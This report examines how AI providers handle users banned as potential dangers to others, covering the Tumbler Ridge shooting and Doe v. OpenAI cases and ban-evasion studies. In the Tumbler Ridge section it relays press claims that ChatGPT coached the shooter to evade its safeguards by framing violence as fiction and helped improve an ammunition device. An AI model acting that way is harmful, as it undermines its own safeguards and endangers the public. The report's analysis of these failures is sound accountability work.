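# What an AI provider should do after banning a user flagged as dangerous

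## What does a ban do, and what is left to do afterwards?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run AI models as online services, which people usually reach through an account. Each company publishes rules, looks for users who break them, and bans users for serious or repeated breaches by closing their accounts. Providers ban people for running scams, sharing a password, or signing up from a country the company does not serve. Sometimes the reason is that a user has talked to a chatbot about hurting other people and the company's reviewers think the user might do it.

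This report is about users who seem likely to harm other people offline. Someone who plans to attack a workplace or kill a relative can do so without a chatbot, so a ban may only end the conversation that revealed the plan. Spammers are outside the report's scope because they do harm through their accounts, and closing an account stops the harm, at least until they open another. People who seem likely to harm only themselves are also outside its scope because they need a different response, built around crisis lines, doctors and family.

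### One account, from flag to appeal

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) is the fullest public description of the procedure. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published it on 28 April, days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge because the company had not told the police about a banned user who later carried out a mass shooting there. Futurism noted in *Too Little, Too Late* that the text doesn't mention that attack or any other.

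Suppose a man who has lost his job spends several evenings asking ChatGPT about his former employer's building, when the staff arrive, and buying a gun. Each question might look harmless on its own. OpenAI runs automated systems over what users type and how they behave. These include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as threats or fraud), language models that reason about a passage before judging it, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. When one of these systems picks out the man's account, it produces a flag, which is an alert that the account may be breaking the rules or may point to real danger.

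A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange and the conversation around it, and looks for any pattern in the man's earlier use. OpenAI has a person do this because software can detect a worrying phrase but miss the intent behind it. For example, a crime novelist could ask the same questions. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case up for closer study.

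That review involves judging both whether the man broke a rule and whether he is likely to hurt someone. A ban requires only a broken rule. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) in force since 20 November prohibits threats, violence and the procurement or use of weapons, so the company can close the account without deciding how dangerous he is. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) go further, allowing it to end a person's access if their use could cause risk or harm to anyone.

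Once a reviewer finds a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off access at once. It wrote in the April statement that this may also mean banning the user's other accounts and taking steps to detect and stop new ones. Keeping the person out in this way takes more work than closing one account. OpenAI did not explain how it finds the other accounts or how often it succeeds.

The terms that users accept are less explicit. The version for users outside Europe has no clause that plainly forbids re-registration, where a banned person opens another account. It requires accurate registration details and forbids users to get around restrictions or protective measures. OpenAI could argue that re-registration breaks the second rule, but a banned user would have to infer this.

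The man learns of the ban from an email or the next time he tries to sign in. The error message quoted in the title of OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted* is the same whether he deleted the account or OpenAI closed it, and the company advises him to check his inbox for an explanation. He may not get one, since OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may notify" a user with details and reasons. According to OpenAI's *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion*, someone who deleted their own account may be able to register again with the same email address after 30 days, while accounts that OpenAI deactivated have a different recovery process.

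In practice that process is an appeal. On its help page about deactivated accounts, OpenAI asks users to follow a link in the email or fill in a web form, and to add any relevant context. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses the ban. Because the appeal comes after the ban, a novelist banned by mistake has no access while waiting.

A referral is a report that a provider makes to the police or another authority on its own initiative, and it is a separate process from a ban. OpenAI investigates further when a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, and it notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user.

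*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI announced the figure on 30 October but did not say how many accounts it had banned (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). The half-yearly counts in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover government data requests and child-safety reports, but not bans. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what share of banned users OpenAI refers. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, may provide some of the missing information.

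The October announcement also included steps short of a ban. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats, according to *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. These measures let the company step in earlier than a ban would, but a determined user may also learn from them which subjects to avoid.

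### How other providers' policies compare

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, warns users whose prompts seem to break its rules and may ban them for repeated violations. The main difference from OpenAI is what a banned person can still do. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the person can no longer use Claude but can log in to the closed account to appeal, delete the account or export its data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Anthropic also says that its replies to appeals are slower than usual.

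A ban by Google can take far more away from the user, because a Google account also gives access to many other services. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated and human review, a notice in the product or by email, and, for repeated violations, restrictions on its AI products or on the whole Google account. Google's *Your account is disabled* explains that a person whose account is disabled can no longer sign in to any Google service or use a Google login on other companies' sites. For some violations, Google will review no more than two appeals. In the most serious cases, such as terrorist content, it may also refuse to let the person download their data.

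A banned user may try to return with a new account. Google writes that it automatically detects and disables accounts made for abuse, but it accepts that many people hold several accounts for ordinary reasons, such as one for work and one for home. A second account is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing by itself, and Google has to establish who is behind it and what it is for.

Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company whose users talk with invented characters, has a much shorter policy. The company may remove content, issue warnings or suspend accounts, and in serious cases may ban users permanently or report them to the police. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reproduces the policy in *Character.ai Community Guidelines* and found the same text in May and October 2026.

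The policies differ most clearly on whether the company will notify the police. OpenAI commits to doing so when a case meets its criteria, whereas Google and Character.AI say only that they may. Anthropic's page on warnings and appeals covers only matters between the company and the banned user.

### What the provider knows about the person

What a provider does next depends on how well it can identify the user. OpenAI collects a paying ChatGPT subscriber's name, contact information such as an email address or phone number, payment card details and transaction history, according to the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*. Under OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company also collects the device's name and identifiers, its operating system and its browser. It estimates the user's general area from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

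The provider also has the user's conversations. A man who names his old employer and describes the street he lives on may reveal more in one evening's chat than in his billing record. The conversations are the only part of the file that bears on what he intends to do.

Free users give no payment card, and they may give a false name or a newly created email address. OpenAI requires some users, but not all, to verify their identity or age, which gives it more reliable information about them. Some people use ChatGPT without logging in, and ConductAtlas recorded changes in May 2026 to the privacy choices OpenAI offers them. A logged-out user leaves the text of the chat and some device and connection data, but no name or contact details unless they type them. They also have no account to close, so OpenAI cannot ban them in the ordinary sense.

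A person who uses an app that another firm has built on the provider's model is even harder to identify. Anthropic bases its warnings to such firms on violations across the firm's entire account, and the firm may be the only one that knows who the user is. A provider can therefore have a detailed description of a planned attack without reliably knowing who wrote it or where that person lives.

### What remains after the account has gone

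A ban ends one account's access to the service. This could matter for the man with the grievance, who loses a tool that might have answered his next question and learns that somebody has noticed. But the provider can no longer read what he types, so it cannot tell whether he has stopped planning.

The banned user's intentions may not have changed. He can return through another account, which is called ban evasion. He might borrow a friend's account or open a new one, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, according to 512 Pixels' *Sam Altman Apologizes to British Columbia Community*. He can also move to another company's chatbot, where the staff don't know about the ban. Or he can download a model whose developer has published the files and run it on his own computer, where he needs no account and no automated system or reviewer checks his conversations.

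Five tasks therefore remain for the provider.

1. Recognise a return. The provider has to notice that a new account belongs to someone it has banned. This takes account linking, which means inferring from shared details or behaviour that two accounts have the same owner. A person who comes back with a new email address, a different device and no payment card gives it little to link.

2. Decide what to do about the person. The ban itself informs only the user, while the police, a parent or a mental health professional might be able to do something about the danger. OpenAI has begun to tell some parents. In July 2026, as Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, reported, it announced notifications for parents with linked accounts when a teenager breaks its rules on violence. For adults, it said in April that it would soon let users name a trusted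 contact, but that depends on the user having chosen one.

3. Consider warning other companies. A provider could pass on a signal, which is a piece of information about an account, such as a scrambled form of its email address. Companies already exchange leads about organised crime: the investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a tip from WhatsApp, and OpenAI later shared what it found with industry partners and authorities. A warning about one individual, based on private conversations and a guess about future violence, would rest on weaker evidence and could do that person more damage.

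4. Handle the stored data lawfully. The conversations behind a ban are possible evidence, a possible means of recognising the person later, and a very private record. The provider has to settle how long to keep them, who may read them, and what to erase when a banned user deletes the account, as Anthropic allows.

5. Correct mistakes. A reviewer can take a story for a plan, and account linking can produce a false match, in which the provider ties an innocent person's account to a banned one. Reversing a ban restores the account but does not withdraw a report that the police already hold. The size of the problem is hard to judge from published figures. In Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* the company counts 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned, for violations of every kind. Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, but there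 was only about one appeal for every 29 bans, and the overall totals do not separate users banned over violence from those who signed up in the wrong country.

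## What happened when two banned ChatGPT users regained access?

OpenAI has struggled with the first and last of these five tasks. In two cases that have reached American courts, it banned a ChatGPT user over apparently violent activity, and the user later regained access. One was the future Tumbler Ridge attacker, who opened another account without OpenAI noticing. The other was a California man who got his account back from OpenAI and, according to a lawsuit, used it to harass his former girlfriend.

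Much of the evidence comes from people suing OpenAI. One law firm, Edelson PC, filed the California suit and the first seven Tumbler Ridge suits, and its complaints give the plaintiffs' account. OpenAI has confirmed part of each story, in a letter to the Canadian government and in emails to the California user. Two judges have issued orders, one about an account and its chat logs and the other about sealed documents, but neither order decided whether OpenAI was to blame.

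### Tumbler Ridge: a ban without a call to the police

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from the small town of Tumbler Ridge in northern British Columbia. According to the American magazine Mother Jones (2026), Van Rootselaar had written extensively about gun violence scenarios. The account then went to human reviewers.

OpenAI closed the account and did not tell the police. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, later told the Canadian government that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning", which it then required before referring a case to the police. Mother Jones reported that a group of employees had debated whether to go to the police before the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet that threshold. The Wall Street Journal first reported the episode, and OpenAI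 confirmed it.

The plaintiffs' account is harsher. According to Edelson PC's (2026) summary of the April complaints, a specialised safety team found a credible and specific threat of gun violence against real people and urged the company's leaders to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national force, but the leaders overruled it. In September, new plaintiffs alleged that the decision came from OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster, reported the allegation in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

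These versions conflict less than they seem. OpenAI's threshold required a threat to be both credible and imminent, and the safety team could have thought this one credible while the leaders saw no sign that an attack was close. In that case the dispute is over the threshold, which OpenAI has since loosened. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it found it today. The allegation about the global affairs team would matter more if the plaintiffs proved it, because it would mean that people responsible for the company's image had overruled those responsible for assessing danger.

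### The second account and the attack

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. O'Leary did not say when, so the account could date from any point in the eight months after the ban. OPB reported that OpenAI said it did not know about the account until after the attack.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school and shot herself. Six of the eight people she killed were children. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted the force about her account after the attack (infonews.ca, *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack*).

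Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, and two days later O'Leary wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence. She acknowledged that OpenAI already had a system for spotting repeat violators, including people who tried to open new accounts after it banned them under its violence policy, but that this system had not led the company to Van Rootselaar's second account. OpenAI found the account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

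OpenAI found the account within about two weeks of getting a name to search for, which suggests that the account was not especially well hidden. The company's records probably held something that tied the account to her, perhaps a name, an email address or a device that also appeared on the banned account. O'Leary did not say what the link was or why the system had missed it. The police may also have supplied a detail that OpenAI lacked, which would make the miss easier to excuse.

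OpenAI runs the same kind of automated checks on every account, so Van Rootselaar's conversations on the second account could also have been flagged. If they were, nobody connected the flag to the earlier ban. She may have written more guardedly the second time, or the systems may have needed stronger evidence than her messages contained. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its systems use to detect possible violence. She also promised better detection of people who evade bans, with priority for the most dangerous, but gave no figures for checking the improvement.

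### The lawsuits and the chat logs

On 29 April, Edelson PC filed seven suits against OpenAI and Sam Altman in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The claims include negligence, wrongful death, product liability, and aiding and abetting. Survivors filed 30 more suits in early September, arguing that OpenAI should have called the police when it closed the first account (The New York Times, 2026). The government of British Columbia is also suing.

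How Van Rootselaar used the second account is still uncertain. Mother Jones published two articles about her conversations in the autumn, the first in September. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) cited two claims from the first article, that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and that it had advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The news agency noted that the magazine did not describe its sources.

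The second article, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), is by Mother Jones journalist Mark Follman and relies on several unnamed sources. The Tyee, a Canadian news site, carried it under a line quoting the chatbot's advice, "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it." Follman also described a conversation about an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed and marked "Jess". ChatGPT called the device "super cute" and later suggested how to make it work better.

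The press coverage of these articles does not show which account the conversations came from, which matters to the case against OpenAI. If they took place before the June ban, OpenAI's reviewers could have read them, and the company would find it harder to argue that it saw no credible planning. If they took place on the second account, closing the first had cut the reviewers off from the person they were worried about while she kept using ChatGPT.

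The chat logs may soon clarify some of this. On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered their release on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had tried to keep them sealed, partly by invoking privacy law. Corley found that the company had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and she called a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because press reports had already made many of the conversations public. This gives the Mother Jones articles some support, since she treated the published conversations as part of the record.

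Corley withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives from the release and gave the two sides 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for filing them under seal. The exchange about the ammunition device may be among them. She also wrote that a central issue in the suits is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The plaintiffs are therefore suing over what the chatbot told her as well as the failure to call the police.

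### Doe v. OpenAI: a ban reversed in a day

A woman suing as Jane Doe filed the second case in the San Francisco Superior Court on 9 April 2026. The court papers do not name the man she accuses. In Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), her lawyers described him as a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur in a severe mental health crisis. Doe had not seen his chat logs when she sued, and relied on documents he had made with ChatGPT and on emails between him and OpenAI, which he had copied to her.

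Some of those emails are the best evidence in the case because OpenAI wrote them. Doe (2026) attached them to *Declaration of Jane Doe*, a statement made under penalty of perjury. She stated that in 2025 the man became convinced he had used ChatGPT to invent a cure for sleep apnea. In July she urged him to get an outside opinion. Because he trusted ChatGPT, she gave him a prompt to paste into it, asking for a frank assessment of his state of mind. He replied that it scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He then had it write psychological reports about her, which he sent to her friends and colleagues.

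On 28 August OpenAI told him it was closing his account for activity in a category called "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed. The company answered the same day that it had carefully reviewed the account, stood by the ban and would consider no further appeals. A day later it told him it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, and apologised for the inconvenience.

Doe's lawyers allege that a human member of the safety team reviewed the account on the second day and decided that the ban was a mistake. The emails are signed only "the OpenAI team", so they neither confirm nor rule this out. In an email dated 29 August, the day after the refusal, OpenAI acknowledged an appeal under the same case number, although the lawyers placed this email before the refusal. The user may have appealed a second time, and someone may have considered that appeal despite the earlier warning, which could explain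 the reversal.

Whether OpenAI was wrong to restore the account depends on what the reviewer was asked to judge, and the label may have been a mistake. The man believed that sleep apnea in pregnant women was suffocating babies on a vast scale, and one of the files he listed for OpenAI was about a claim of 400 million such suffocations a night. The lawyers relied heavily on a conversation in his account titled "Fetal suffocation calculation". The law professor Eugene Volokh read the exhibits for The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) and thought the title probably referred to this theory, though he called this guesswork. A classifier could have mistaken talk of mass suffocation for talk of weapons.

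If so, the second reviewer may have been right that the man was not making a weapon. But a reviewer checking only the weapons label could have missed whether he was a danger to anyone, which was what mattered to Doe. Her lawyers say the logs contained the names of people he was targeting. They also say the reviewed account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", but they know that title from a screenshot he sent Doe around 25 September, which cannot show that the conversation already existed in August. Elsewhere in the complaint, they cite the same screenshot as proof that he grew worse after OpenAI restored his access.

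### The warnings that followed

The user's restored account lacked his paid subscription, and he soon sent emails to OpenAI's trust and safety address demanding it back. According to the complaint, one of these emails linked to a ChatGPT report that scored Doe's behaviour and gave her full name. On 31 August a support agent treated the matter as a login problem and asked for a screen recording. The user answered that it was "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing roughly 215 scientific papers, so fast that he had no time to read them.

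None of this was a threat, and a support agent handling many complaints could easily have taken him for an eccentric customer. Doe's message was much clearer. On 13 November the man emailed OpenAI under the subject line "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY" and blind-copied her. She wrote to the company that day, copying an FBI address and a San Francisco police officer. She named him as her former boyfriend and stalker, gave his email address and described the reports. She asked OpenAI to permanently ban him and all his associated accounts, and to preserve his data.

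OpenAI's support desk replied the next day that Doe's report was "extremely serious and troubling". It added that OpenAI takes appropriate action where it identifies violations, but that for privacy reasons it could not discuss what it did about a particular user. Her lawyers described this more strongly, as a promise of "appropriate action". Doe heard nothing more, and she concluded from the messages she kept receiving that he still had access.

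The messages became more threatening. On 31 December he left a voicemail warning that she did not have much time to get out of the situation without going to prison "or walking away with your legs intact". The same day he sent her and her family a message in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and numbers, and told them to have an AI decode it. The decoded message said that she had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive. The complaint alleges that he used ChatGPT to encode it. On 6 January he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?"

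Police arrested him later that month, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A criminal court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On 8 April the court ordered his release because the state had not moved him there in time.

### What Doe asked for and what the judge ordered

Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI on the day of the release order and sued the next day. In Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), they asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until a court can hear the matter fully. Judge Harold Kahn heard the application on 13 April. The table compares Doe's five requests with OpenAI's offer, as her lawyers described it, and with the terms that reporters and Volokh's research assistant gave in their accounts of the hearing.

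| Doe's request | OpenAI's offer before the hearing | Reported order of 13 April |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the man off his account and all other OpenAI products | Suspend his accounts, pending a full review | Accounts stay suspended until a hearing on 6 May |
| Make sure that he has not opened new accounts | Take some steps to stop him opening new ones | None reported |
| Tell Doe if he tries to use ChatGPT | No commitment | None reported |
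| Warn other potential victims and the police if he appears to pose a threat | No commitment | None reported |
| Preserve his chat logs and hand them over | No commitment to hand them over | Copies go to Doe's lawyers by 17 April |

The suspension changed little at first, because OpenAI had already agreed to it. Doe's lawyers objected that the company had suspended this man before and then let him back, and the order stopped it from doing so again before 6 May. OpenAI had objected that cutting off his access might infringe his right to free speech. The handover of the logs let Doe find out whether he had written about hurting her, which she could not otherwise do, and she wanted to use them to seek protection from the police and the courts.

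OpenAI's public account of the episode omits Doe's earlier report. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), a spokesperson said that the company had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts" and was reviewing the suit. Three days later, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported the company's position that it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. But its support desk had answered Doe's report by email on 14 November, nearly five months earlier. The people who dealt with her lawyers may not have known about that email.

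### How the two failures differ

OpenAI never reversed its ban on Van Rootselaar, but she evaded it by opening a second account. The company's system for detecting banned users who return missed her. A better system might have closed the second account sooner, but OpenAI would still not have alerted the police unless it had also changed its mind about referring her.

Better account linking would have made no difference to the ban in Doe's case, because the man returned to the same account that OpenAI had closed, and the company had handled his appeal and answered his emails. OpenAI needed someone to look beyond the weapons label in August, or to connect Doe's November report with the summer ban. According to her lawyers, his account stayed open and unrestricted until they intervened in April.

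## How well do bans work on other platforms?

Van Rootselaar's second account is a single case, so it cannot show how often bans fail. Social networks and dating apps have banned people for much longer than AI providers have, and outsiders have checked some of the results. They have used different measures, and a ban can succeed by one and fail by another. Journalists have tested whether a banned person can sign up again. Academics have mostly studied deplatforming, the removal of a person or group from an online service, usually a social network. They have looked at how the removed people behave on other sites and how the followers they leave behind change.

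### Getting back in

The most direct test of whether banned users can re-register comes from dating apps. Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid and Plenty of Fish. It promises in its safety policy that when someone reports a user for assault, it will ban every account it finds associated with that user. Starting in April 2024, reporters from the Dating Apps Reporting Project created Tinder accounts, reported them for sexual assault, waited for Tinder to ban them and then tried to sign up again. They repeatedly succeeded with the same name, birthday and profile photos, according to The Markup's *Dating App Cover-Up* (2025). They could also join the other three apps with those details.

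heise online's *Tinder and Co* reported that the team created more than 50 test accounts and got similar results in two rounds, the second in January and February 2025. Pulitzer Center's *How We Investigated the Dating App Company Match Group* (2025) explains that the reporters took their methods from guides that app users had posted on Reddit and elsewhere, and that the methods needed no significant technical knowledge. The tests therefore show that an ordinary person who reads a guide can return, but not how many banned people try.

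When the reporters tested again in December 2025, Hinge, OkCupid and Plenty of Fish still let banned users back in under the same name and photos, according to The Markup's *Dating App Rape Survivors File Lawsuit Accusing Hinge, Tinder of “Accommodating Rapists”* (2025). The reporters also looked up accounts they had opened after bans in the February tests, and every one they checked was still in good standing. Match Group had not detected these users when they signed up or in the ten months since.

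Match Group had the information it needed to notice banned users who came back. When one of its apps bans someone for a serious offence, a database called Sentinel records the person's phone number and email address, and the system is meant to ban anyone who uses either on any of the group's apps. Sentinel also stores IP addresses, photos and dates of birth, but internal documents that The Markup obtained show that Match Group did not ban a user when only those details matched on a sister app. None of the apps required photo identification, so a banned person could return with a new phone number and email address.

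OkCupid had gone further, according to Michael Lawrie, who ran its safety team until 2022. He described a tool that automatically banned any profile linked to a banned phone number, photo or web address. Yet in the December test, OkCupid also accepted banned users with their old photos. Either the company had stopped using the tool or the tool no longer caught these users. OpenAI's failure to spot Van Rootselaar's second account may have been similar, if its automatic checks did not act on details the company already had.

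The dating app Hinge failed to keep out Stephen Matthews, a Denver cardiologist, after a woman reported him for rape in September 2020. He was still on the app in January 2023, when another woman reported him, and within days he drugged a third. A jury later convicted him of 35 counts of drugging or sexually assaulting 11 women, and a judge sentenced him to 158 years to life in prison. Six women are suing Match Group, which owns Hinge. They allege that the company told one survivor it had permanently banned him, while he remained active on Hinge and the app promoted his profile. Matthews never hid his identity. He may have come back under his own name, or Hinge may never have closed his account properly.

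Match Group told the reporters that it takes every report seriously and vigilantly removes and blocks accounts that break its rules. It has also begun to tighten sign-up. Tinder now asks some new users for a video selfie, which facial recognition software compares with their profile photos. The Markup doubted that this check would have stopped Matthews, because it confirms that users match their profiles, and he matched his. Match Group's chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, told investors that some of the company's safety tools were reducing monthly active users, though with little effect on revenue.

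Social networks publish enforcement figures, but these are harder to interpret than test results. Reddit, a network of thousands of discussion forums, issued 6,195,381 temporary and permanent suspensions in 2022, according to Hypebeast's *Reddit Says It's Banning More Users Who Post Harmful Content*. Permanent suspensions rose by 200% from the previous year, which the company attributed partly to stricter enforcement against ban evasion. The increase could mean that more banned users were coming back or that Reddit was catching more of them. The total also counts some accounts more than once and includes spammers and harassers as well as ban evaders.

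Evidence on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is mixed. A case from June 2026 shows that it can link accounts when its staff look. Meta permanently closed a man's Instagram account, which had more than 70,000 followers, after he posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. It also disabled other accounts linked to him, two of which had targeted her, according to *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) by the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions. But Meta did this only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, who passed the case to internal reviewers.

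In DRF's *Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts* (2026), an advocacy group complained that banned people repeatedly return to Meta's platforms with new accounts or VPNs, which hide the user's real IP address. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on the case, most of them from users who disputed their bans or did not understand them. Some commenters said that Meta had closed their new accounts because it forbids anyone to sign up again after a ban. A rule like this makes a mistaken ban harder to escape.

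AI providers have also seen banned users return, although the evidence mostly concerns businesses. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so they went through resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how these resellers spread traffic over large networks of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

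The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a keen individual user could also reach. Anthropic caught the companies through features the accounts shared, such as payment methods, IP addresses, timing and near-identical prompts. A banned user who opens one new account to continue planning an attack leaves no such pattern. They may also be able to hide among the resellers' customers, since Anthropic found one network mixing the distillation traffic with unrelated requests. The provider's records would then describe the reseller's account rather than the banned user.

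### What banned people do on other sites

Some banned people move to a service with looser rules instead of coming back. Gab, a social network that markets itself as a home for free speech, attracted many users whom Twitter or Reddit had suspended. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues (2021) collected 29 million Gab posts and searched for suspended Twitter and Reddit accounts with the same profile names as Gab accounts. Because two strangers can choose the same name, they trained a program to judge whether both accounts belonged to one person. The program was right 94.5% of the time and matched 3,074 Twitter users and 5,216 Reddit users to Gab accounts.

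Many of these people seem to have gone to Gab because of the suspension. Among the Reddit users, 76% opened their Gab accounts after their last post on Reddit, and in a group of 1,961 Twitter users, 59% did so after they were last active on Twitter. The researchers started with people already on Gab and worked backwards, so these figures don't show what share of banned people moved there. The sample leaves out anyone who gave up social media or chose a new name to avoid being found.

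The suspended users posted more per day on Gab than they had before. Ali and colleagues measured hostility with Google's Perspective software, which scores text for how toxic readers are likely to find it. The former Reddit users became more toxic overall. Among the former Twitter users, about 60% became slightly less toxic and 20% became much more so. An average for the whole group would hide that 20%, which matters to anyone worried about violence. The former Twitter users also had far fewer followers, with an average of 7,764 before the move and 167 on Gab.

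Reddit has also banned or restricted whole forums, and some of these re-formed elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two of them. In November 2017, Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, some of whom admired mass murderers. In February 2020, it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. In each case the leaders had a replacement website ready or built one quickly. The researchers compared the 120 days before each measure with the 120 days after.

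| Over 120 days | The_Donald on Reddit | The_Donald on its own site | Incels on Reddit | Incels on their own site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who posted | 80,002 | 38,510 | 18,088 | 2,270 |
| Posts and comments | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 358,000 | 411,000 |

Both communities lost most of their participants, and fewer new people found them. The effect on the amount of posting is less clear. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimated the sudden drop at the time of the move by fitting one line to daily activity before it and another to activity after it, leaving out the 15 days on either side. They found that daily posts fell by an amount equal to 55% of their earlier average for The_Donald and 73% for the incels. But the raw totals in the table fell only about 10% for The_Donald, where activity surged during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and rose about 15% for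 the incels. Far fewer incels were writing, but those who remained each wrote about nine times as much as the average member had on Reddit.

That increase does not necessarily mean that the ban provoked anyone, because the people who moved had already been the most active members. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared the same people before and after the move by matching identical usernames on the old and new sites, which gave them 8,651 users from The_Donald and 286 incels. The typical matched user posted less after the move, by roughly 40% among The_Donald's users and 30% among the incels. In both groups the busiest quarter cut their posting by about three quarters. The quietest quarter roughly doubled theirs among The_Donald's users and nearly quadrupled it among the incels. Some of that pattern is probably chance, because people selected for an unusually busy or quiet few months tend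 to return towards their usual level.

The_Donald became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats or leftists, the share that Perspective rated as highly toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier level. It then fell slowly, at a rate that would have taken about 150 days to undo the rise. The incels' posts showed no significant change in toxicity.

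Results from other sites vary in the same way. Members of two other banned Reddit forums moved to Voat, a similar site with fewer rules. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) found that, for most of them, the share of messages that were toxic rose from about 20% on Reddit to almost 40% on Voat. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) studied Gettr, a Twitter clone popular with the American far right. Users banned from Twitter were five times as active on Gettr as users who still had accounts on both sites. But the users with both accounts were more toxic on Twitter, where they could pick fights with political opponents, than on Gettr, where most people agreed with them.

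These studies therefore partly measure differences between sites rather than changes in users. A site with few moderators keeps posts that Twitter or Reddit would have deleted, so a user's average toxicity score can rise there even if his beliefs haven't changed. This makes toxicity scores weak evidence about whether a ban makes a dangerous user more dangerous.

*Safe Havens for Hate*, a book by Columbia University professor Tamar Mitts, tracks more than 100 hate groups and militant organisations across platforms (reviewed in Stabile, 2025, *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*). Mitts found that people who moved to Gab after Twitter suspended them became significantly more likely to post hateful content and to engage with posts from the Oath Keepers, an American militia. Mitts also argues that organised groups plan for bans by using several services,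 so that losing one does not silence them. These groups weigh the larger audience on a big platform against the greater freedom on a small one.

The same happened when an entire network, the lightly moderated site Parler, went offline in January 2021. Its users spent more time on other fringe sites, and their total activity on such sites did not fall significantly, according to *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*. The researchers measured reading as well as posting. Studies that count only public posts on one or two sites can miss much of what people do after a ban, since some of it happens on services such as Telegram, where fewer messages are public.

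### Removing the forum but not the user

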